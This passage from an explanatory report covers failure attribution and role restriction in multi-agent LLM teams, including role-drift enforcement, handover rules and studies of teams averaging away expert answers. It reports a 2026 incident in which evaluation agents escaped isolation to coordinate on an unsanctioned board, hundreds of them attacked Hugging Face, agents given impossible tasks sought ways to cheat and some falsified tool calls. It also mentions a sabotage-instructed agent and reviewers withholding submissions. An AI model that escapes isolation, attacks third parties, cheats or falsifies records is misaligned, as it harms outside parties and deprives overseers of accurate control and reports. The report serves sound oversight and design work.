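In the second row, correcting C means repairing both its checking and its writing. The report then succeeds whatever B does, so B gets no blame and an engineer has no reason to look at B's arithmetic. Counting periods keeps B's error visible and shows that C's two faults need different repairs. Periods can overlap, and C's do here because it kept the duty to check while it was writing.

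The analyst can add up these shares over many runs by role as well as by agent. If missed checks keep causing failures but a different agent is the checker each time, totals for each agent would hide the pattern. The analyst should calculate the shares by period in every run, because an agent's share as a whole isn't the sum of its periods' shares. In the example, the shares for C's two periods add up to 5/6, but C's share as a whole agent is 1.

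### Teams that average away the right answer

*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* provides the best evidence of failures that no single agent caused. It studied teams of four equal agents with no assigned roles. The agents gave their individual opinions, discussed the problem for four rounds, and then voted. In one task they ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a crash on the Moon, and the error was the total distance between their ranking and NASA's. One agent received the information behind the correct ranking.

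The table shows how much larger the teams' errors were than the expert agent's when it worked alone. The other two tasks were ranking survival items after a yacht fire and ranking candidates for student president.

| Task | Team not told who the expert was | Team told |
|---|---|---|
| Moon survival | 79% | 82% |
| Lost at sea | 56% | 59% |
| Student president | 99% | 74% |

Telling the team who the expert was hardly helped, so identifying the expert wasn't the main difficulty. A language model coded the agents' behaviour in the discussions, and two people who checked 50 of them agreed with its coding 94% of the time. Teams did worse when non-experts proposed a compromise between the expert's view and their own (a correlation of 0.55 with the size of the shortfall on the Moon task) and better when non-experts deferred to the expert (−0.44). Teams also did worse when the expert gave way. The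 correlations for the yacht task were in the same direction but weren't significant.

A simplified example shows why such failures are hard to attribute. An expert puts an item in 13th place, three other agents put it 5th, and the team takes the average, which is 7th. The answer is acceptable if it is within three places of the expert's. If one non-expert adopts the expert's view, the average moves to 9th, which still fails. At least two would have to do so for the answer to pass, so no single error is decisive. The three non-experts each get a Shapley share of one third, or a degree of responsibility of one half. Neither measure singles out an agent to repair, because the fault is in how the team combines opinions.

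Whether each compromise was reasonable depends on what the agent knew. An agent that doesn't know who the expert is can reasonably give some weight to everyone's opinion. That's harder to defend when the prompt names the expert, so failures in that case are closer to several agents making the same mistake than to diffuse causation.

The study's losses of 6.3% to 41.1% on machine-learning benchmarks, mentioned earlier, are relative to an ideal that picks the right agent for every question. The teams lost about 0.6% to 14% relative to the best single model on each benchmark. When told which agent had the most expertise on each question, they beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks. The case for harmful compromise therefore depends mainly on the ranking tasks, for which the teams used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, two small and now old models.

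Newer models haven't eliminated the problem. Anthropic gave groups of four agents facts that pointed to the wrong option unless each agent shared what only it knew. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups running on the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

Compromise also gives a team some protection against sabotage. In the ranking study, one agent instructed to sabotage the answer did little damage. Making agents defer more readily to experts could remove that protection, especially if an agent can claim to be the expert.

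### When identical agents make the same choice

Many agents may also fail for one shared reason. In Anthropic's experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave a code branch the same name, and all 18 were running on the same model. Anthropic explains that agents differ only in their context, software and underlying model, so when these are alike and one agent makes a bad decision, many others are likely to make it too.

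In another of its experiments, agents shared a system with limited capacity for running jobs. With no other way to coordinate, they set up programs that tried to submit jobs as often as 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests.

Correcting one agent's behaviour would barely have reduced the congestion. If 30 identical agents had contributed equally, each would get a Shapley share of 1/30, which is correct but doesn't help anyone decide what to repair. It makes more sense to treat the shared model or prompt as the fault and change it for every agent in the re-run. If the congestion then disappears, the analyst has found a fault that an engineer can repair.

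If three independent checkers each miss an error 20% of the time, all three miss it 0.8% of the time. If they run on the same model and always miss the same errors, all three miss it 20% of the time. Three apparent lapses may then have a single cause, which swapping roles among the agents wouldn't remove. Anthropic expects agents in the real world to vary more, because they will have different contexts and won't all run on its models.

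### Investigating 1,200 agents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation during a cybersecurity evaluation found a way to communicate, and many of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 took part in the attack.

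The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They had 1.2 million entries from the board, most of them fragments of files, and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, many millions of tokens long. The transcripts didn't record when each action happened, so the investigators found places where an agent had seen the current time and estimated the times in between. When they hid known times and estimated them the same way, the median error was 12 seconds. Where known times were scarce, the worst estimate was about nine hours off, which matters if a verdict depends on who acted first.

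To check whether the transcripts were complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and searched for the action that had written each one. They found it for 93 and could link another six to an agent. With an earlier set of about 285 transcripts, OpenAI could trace only a quarter of a larger sample of attack-related messages to an author. Any analyst with a shared board can run this test before drawing conclusions from the record.

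They grouped the activity in several ways:

- By agent, using the names agents gave themselves on the board. Tracing messages to transcripts showed that a name usually belonged to one agent, although there were cases of mistaken identity.
- By type of message, such as a question, a result or an attempt to coordinate.
- By project, which required a language model to read the surrounding context. It couldn't reliably separate two of the broad categories, so the investigators merged them.
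- By assignment. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had at some point received work that originated, directly or indirectly, with one coordinating agent.

These groupings can show how an instruction spread, but it's much harder to say who was responsible for not stopping it. In one case, an agent announced a high-stakes plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did. If every silence counts as a fault, every agent that could have read the announcement shares the blame.

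Wijk and colleagues couldn't explain why many agents stopped at the same time early on 12 July. Some transcripts had missing sections, and at least 7% contained tool calls that agents had falsified, apparently as small tests. The researchers found no sign of more extensive tampering but couldn't rule it out.

They also had to leave much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. The analyst agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reviewing.

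The records don't show whether any one agent was decisive. One agent created the main message board, but others had set up a different board about five hours earlier, so stopping that agent might only have moved the conversation elsewhere. Impossible tasks were also a shared cause. The evaluation's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks could not be completed as intended, and the agents given those tasks were usually the ones that began looking for ways to cheat. A re-run with only solvable tasks could test how much this contributed, but OpenAI had withdrawn the model behind about 95% of the agents involved, so neither the investigators nor OpenAI's own researchers could run it.

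## How far to restrict role changes

If C had been required to keep the checking role until another agent took it over, somebody would probably have caught B's error in the market report. Even if nobody had, an analyst could at least have named the agent responsible for catching it. But the same rule might also have left the section on competitors unwritten. Whoever sets up a self-organising team has to decide how much freedom to take from the agents to make failures easier to explain.

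### Five levels of restriction

| Level | What becomes traceable | What the team loses |
|---|---|---|
| Free roles with a role record | Which duties each agent claimed, and when a duty had no holder | Very little, but duties can still lapse |
| Free choice of role in a fixed speaking order | Who acted before whom, and what each agent had seen | Speed, and the chance to return to earlier work |
| Role changes only at set points, with an explicit handover | Who held each duty between handovers | Quick reactions between the set points |
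| Enforced role contracts | Which messages went beyond the sender's role | Useful work outside the role, and some computing time |
| Fixed roles | Who should have acted in any run, and which roles fail most often over many runs | A division of labour that suits the task |

Free roles suit work in which agents depend little on one another. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt, a shared forum and 15 open-source projects to search for security vulnerabilities. The agents built their own tools and began to specialise. Running on Claude Mythos Preview, they found 266 vulnerabilities, while agents that each searched an assigned part of the code found 21. The comparison is skewed towards the free agents, because they used about four times as many tokens and made roughly half their finds outside the assigned directories. Inside those directories, the cost per vulnerability was similar. But the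 two methods had only 12 finds in common, so the free agents looked in places that a designer hadn't assigned. If one agent missed a bug, the others' work didn't suffer, so a role record is probably enough for such a team.

A fixed speaking order, as in the Sequential protocol that did best in Dochkina's comparison, slows a team down because the agents take turns. She suggests having groups take turns instead, with the agents in each group working at the same time and seeing what the earlier groups finished. Sixteen agents in groups of four would need four rounds instead of 16. Agents within a group could still duplicate each other's work, and the order of their actions would be unclear.

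For role changes at set points, *XFlow* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a language for writing a team's rules as a program. Each handover names a condition and a receiver, and may give a reason. The software transfers the responsibility only if the condition holds, and it logs the transfer. For example, a draft might pass to the publisher only after a reviewer has approved it. In the market report, the condition for C's move could have been that another agent had accepted responsibility for the checking.

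The XFlow experiments give some idea of how such rules affect compliance and task success. On simulated customer-service tasks, an agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash followed company policy in 63.7% of telecom cases without XFlow and in all of them with it, while task success stayed near 100%. In retail, compliance rose from 95.6% to 99.1%, but success fell from 87.6% to 85.8%. The tests applied rules such as "get the customer's confirmation before changing a booking" to a single agent, so they don't show how well handovers between agents work.

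A handover can also lose the duty it was meant to pass on. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) examines this with simulated office tasks. A reviewer with the full record finds an obstacle, such as a missing approval, and another agent writes a handover note. An executor then chooses an action without seeing the full policy. The baseline policy requires the executor to stop for an explicit obstacle but not for a caveat, so a note that softens "needs approval" to "approval may be needed" could let a forbidden action through. *Facts Without Rules* (2026) compares formats for these notes, from free text to a schema with separate fields. A required field for open duties seems safer than a prose summary, because the software can reject a handover that leaves it blank.

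In theory, fixed roles give the analyst the most information, but agents can drift from them. Cao and colleagues found that holding models to their roles reduced accuracy, so even fixed roles may need enforcement.

### How Agent Trajectory Control enforces a role

Maliha and colleagues' Agent Trajectory Control (ATC) system intercepts each message before the other agents see it. It scores how far the message departs from the sender's role, rewrites the message, and scores the new version.

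Each role has a contract that lists required and prohibited behaviours. The role also has a list of permitted speech acts, such as asserting, verifying or delegating. The designer supplies a description of the role and examples of suitable messages.

ATC converts each message, together with its context, into a vector (a list of numbers that represents what the message does). The descriptions and examples define a subspace for each role, meaning a set of directions typical of that role's messages. The drift score has four parts:

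- Deviation is the squared length of the part of the vector that lies outside the agent's own role subspace.
- Leakage is the squared length of the part that lies inside the combined subspace of all the other roles.
- The speech-act part adds up a classifier's confidence in every speech act the role doesn't permit. If the classifier is 70% confident that a message delegates work and the sender may not delegate, this adds 0.7.
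- The contract part counts the prohibited behaviours that are present and the required ones that are missing.

The total is a weighted sum:

E = 1.00 × deviation + 1.00 × leakage + 0.50 × speech acts + 0.75 × contract breaches

In a pilot, Maliha and colleagues used a fixed rubric to label turns from existing traces as stable or drifted. The four averages for the drifted turns were 0.57, 0.49, 0.36 and 0.31, which gives a score of 1.47. Stable turns averaged 0.36.

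Deviation and leakage partly measure the same thing. Suppose a vector has a component of 0.8 along the agent's own role and 0.6 along another agent's role, and the two roles are at right angles. The 0.6 component adds its square, 0.36, to both deviation and leakage. Some of the 0.76 correlation mentioned earlier may therefore come from how the two measures are defined.

To correct a message with vector z, ATC looks within the agent's own subspace for the vector z′ that minimises

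‖z′ − z‖² + λ‖Qz′‖²

Here Qz′ is the part of z′ that lies in the other roles' subspace. The first term keeps the new vector close to the original, and the second penalises overlap with other roles. The main experiments use λ = 0.5. A language model then rewrites the message to fit the target. In one example, an executor says it will mark a request as approved in the shared memory. In the rewritten message, the executor says it will respond once the memory-writer has updated the record and the verifier has confirmed the approval.

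Maliha and colleagues' algorithm releases the rewritten message whatever its new score, although they describe the second scoring as a check before the message enters the conversation. Their mathematical guarantee covers only the target vector, so the rewritten message could score worse than the original. A team that wants to block high-scoring messages would have to set a maximum score and decide what happens to messages that exceed it.

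Rewriting also makes the cause of a failure harder to find, because the other agents react to words the sender didn't write. ATC logs both versions, and an analyst needs to compare them before blaming the sender. In an audit of 100 turns in which roles legitimately overlapped, Maliha and colleagues found harmful corrections in 5.6% of cases. With λ at 2, the rate was 18.4%.

If C had a checker's contract throughout the market report, ATC might turn C's section on competitors into a comment about checking. To prevent this, the software would need to load a writer's contract when C changed roles, which is possible only for roles with contracts and examples prepared in advance. Roles that agents invent during a run have neither. A contract for D would have been more useful, since it could have required confirmation of the final check before publication.

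### What the tests of Agent Trajectory Control measured

Maliha and colleagues compared ATC with seven alternatives: a single agent, role prompts alone, a role label on every message, a shared memory system, two methods that edit a model's internal activations, and a fixed workflow with a prescribed order of communication. The fixed workflow had the highest task success of the seven in every comparison. The table shows the fixed workflow's score followed by ATC's.

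| Team | Enterprise workflows | General collaboration | Software repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 agents, same model | 68.1 → 74.6 | 61.9 → 68.7 | 36.9 → 42.3 |
| 10 agents, five model families | 67.5 → 75.8 | 62.1 → 70.2 | 36.8 → 43.6 |
| 12 agents, at least five families | 66.8 → 76.4 | 61.5 → 71.1 | 36.4 → 44.2 |

On enterprise workflows, ATC's success rate ranged from 72.9% with five agents to 76.4% with 12, and was 75.1% with 16. With 12 agents, it used about 5% more tokens than the fixed workflow and took 14% longer. Of these tests, the closest to a role change during a run was a stress test that revised an earlier decision and checked whether agents respected the new division of labour. ATC succeeded 72.1% of the time in that test, and the fixed workflow 58.6%.

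For the 12-agent team, the average drift score on enterprise workflows fell from 0.29 to 0.11. This isn't strong evidence, because ATC rewrites messages to fit the same subspaces that the score uses. Role consistency rose from 78.2% to 93.5%, and this measure is somewhat more independent because a separate automated judge scores it. Task success is the most independent of the three. Maliha and colleagues didn't test whether ATC makes it easier to find the agent and step responsible for a failure.

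The gains may also be smaller for stronger agents. ATC's best team solved 44.2% of the software repairs. Li and colleagues report that, on the same benchmark, a single agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 77.4% without XFlow and 79.8% with it.

### Three ways to organise a game studio

Anthropic compared loose and tighter arrangements on a much longer task. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based, open-world fantasy game that people could play in a web browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and each group shared a forum and a code repository. The researchers tried five Claude models and three prompts:

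- Free teams: agents should form teams and work with each other.
- Prescribed roles: the prompt specified which kinds of team to form, such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing.
- A designated chief: one agent was the chief executive, and the others had to take assignments from it.

The prompts made little difference, and under all three the games had baffling interfaces, were very hard to learn and didn't run at human speed. When every result is bad, though, it is easy to miss a real advantage of one arrangement. The prescribed roles were also fairly loose, since they named types of team without fixing each agent's duties.

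The model made much more difference to how the agents worked. An agent contributes code by opening a pull request, a proposed change that someone merges into the main version or leaves out. In groups of 80, agents on Claude Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and agents on Claude Opus 4.6 opened 980, but merged few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents abandoned them. Agents on newer models merged most of their pull requests.

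Anthropic also measured code sharing, the weighted average introduced earlier. The score is 0 for an agent that works only on its own files and close to 1 for one that makes only small contributions to other agents' files. The published figures are the median agent's score in each group.

Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mainly by sharing little code. Only Claude Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with a relatively high degree of sharing. Changing the model can therefore alter how easily an analyst can trace an error to the agent that made it, even if the role prompt stays the same. Anthropic averaged the merge rate and the degree of sharing over the three prompts, so readers can't tell from the published figures whether prescribed roles affected either measure.

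### Why the performance results seem to conflict

Two further studies help explain why roles improve results in some tests and not in others. In *Beyond Division of Labor*, Yang, Thakur and colleagues (2026) gave maths and science problems to a planner, an executor and a reviewer, then removed their role instructions. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) compared professional labels with no role.

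| Study | Comparison | Task | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maliha and colleagues | Enforced contracts or a fixed workflow | Workflows, collaboration, software repairs | One to five or more families | Enforcement 5.4 to 9.6 points better |
| Dochkina | Self-chosen or fixed roles | Synthetic business tasks, scored by an LLM | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM-5 | Self-chosen roles 3.5% better, 9.6% worse |
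| Anthropic | Free teams, prescribed roles or a chief | Building a game | Five Claude models | Little difference |
| Yang and colleagues | Role prompts or none | Problems with known answers | gemma-4, gpt-oss, Llama 3.3 | First answers no better with roles, recovery worse |
| *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* | Professional labels or none | Data analysis | GPT-4o-mini | No gain from labels |

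Maliha and Dochkina's findings are compatible. ATC was tested only against other ways of keeping agents in roles that a designer had chosen, not against agents that chose their own. Dochkina's experiment had no enforced contracts. The scoring also differed. The enterprise benchmark includes permissions and approval decisions, so an agent can fail a task just by exceeding its authority, whereas Dochkina's judge scored the finished work regardless of which agent did it.

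Yang and colleagues ran all three agents on the same model, so roles had less to contribute. All three agents gave their own final answer in at most 12% of first rounds with roles, compared with at least 85% without them. Removing roles therefore largely ended the division of labour, but first answers were no less accurate.

The roles made a difference after a wrong answer, because the reviewer decided when to submit. Teams had six rounds, and an evaluator that knew the correct answer gave them a hint after each wrong submission. With gemma-4 on the maths problems, when the first answer was wrong, teams with roles submitted an average of 1.27 times per run and recovered in 22% of runs, while teams without roles submitted 3.20 times and recovered in 61%. When the researchers kept the role prompts but forced a submission every round, recovery rose from 20% to 61% on a subset of 400 problems.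 That was a single exploratory run, but it suggests that most of the harm came from the reviewer's power to withhold approval. The study did not penalise wrong submissions, whereas publishing a wrong report has consequences.

Yang and colleagues also tried strictly enforcing message formats that gave the planner nowhere to put an answer. Between 8% and 17% of those runs never finished, because agents kept producing messages that the software rejected. With unfinished runs counted as failures, accuracy changed by −2.25, −0.5 and +1.75 percentage points for the three models, and only the first change was statistically significant. ATC avoids this rejection problem by rewriting messages instead.

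Together, these studies don't show that tighter roles generally improve or harm performance. Restrictions probably help most when the task has rules about who may do what, and a role label alone seems to have little effect.

The benefit to failure analysis is harder to estimate because none of these studies measured it, but a rough calculation shows how large it would need to be. Suppose a team handles 1,000 tasks a month and a restriction lowers its success rate by two percentage points, causing 20 more failures a month. The restriction is worthwhile if it helps engineers prevent more than 20 failures a month whose causes they would otherwise have missed. One repair can have an effect that large, as when Cemri and colleagues' change to ChatDev's workflow contributed to a 9.4% gain. For a team that runs only a few times, the same loss would be much harder to recover.

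### Choosing which roles may change

A single strong agent is worth trying on the task before choosing a level of restriction, because it has no handovers to trace. Maliha and colleagues' teams beat a single agent by a wide margin, but the teams in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* fell short of their best member. If a team does better, the procedure below is a way to restrict only the duties that seem to need it. It is a proposal based on the evidence above, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

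1. Give every critical duty a named holder. Checking, approval and irreversible actions such as publishing, paying or deleting always need one. The software should block an irreversible action if no agent holds the duty to check or approve, or if the approval covers an earlier version. This would have stopped D at step 9 of the market report.
2. Keep the author and the approver apart. Accountants call this separation of duties, and *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) describes its use in financial services, where one agent prepares a transaction and another validates it. When roles can change, the rule has to follow the agent's identifier. If C writes a section and later becomes the checker again, it still must not approve that section.
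3. Let the holder of a critical duty leave only after another agent has accepted it. The handover should list exactly what remains to be checked.
4. Let searching, calculating, drafting and assembling float. An analyst can trace a wrong figure through the file versions whoever produced it. Weaker models may still do better with fixed roles, as GLM-5 did in Dochkina's test.
5. Don't require approval for harmless tests. Agents should be able to run code or query a reliable evaluator freely, even if they need approval to release the result. Set a limit on refusals too, after which a person decides. In Yang and colleagues' maths runs with gemma-4, 84 of the 316 teams with roles whose first graded answer was wrong never submitted anything.

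The team can then start with free roles for everything else, and the role record will show whether that is enough.

| Measurement | Response |
|---|---|
| Any irreversible action without a current approval | Block such actions in software immediately |
| Duties often have no holder after a role change | Allow changes only at set points, with an accepted handover |
| Agents' functions often differ from their claimed roles | Enforce contracts for the roles concerned |
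| Analysts often can't agree who had a duty, even with the record | Fix the roles that carry that duty |
| The same function fails whichever agent performs it | Repair the shared prompt, tool or model and leave the roles alone |

What counts as "often" depends on how much harm a failure does. A few clean runs can't rule out a rare problem. If no duty lapses in n independent runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true lapse rate is about 3/n. Thirty clean runs are therefore compatible with a lapse in one run out of ten, and ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300.

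After tightening a rule, the team should run the same tasks under the old and new versions and compare task success, unfinished runs and refusals to approve. An analyst can test whether failures have become easier to trace by planting the same errors and dropped duties under both versions and counting how many of them investigators find. If the new rule leaves more runs unfinished and investigators find no more of the planted faults, the team should go back to the old one.
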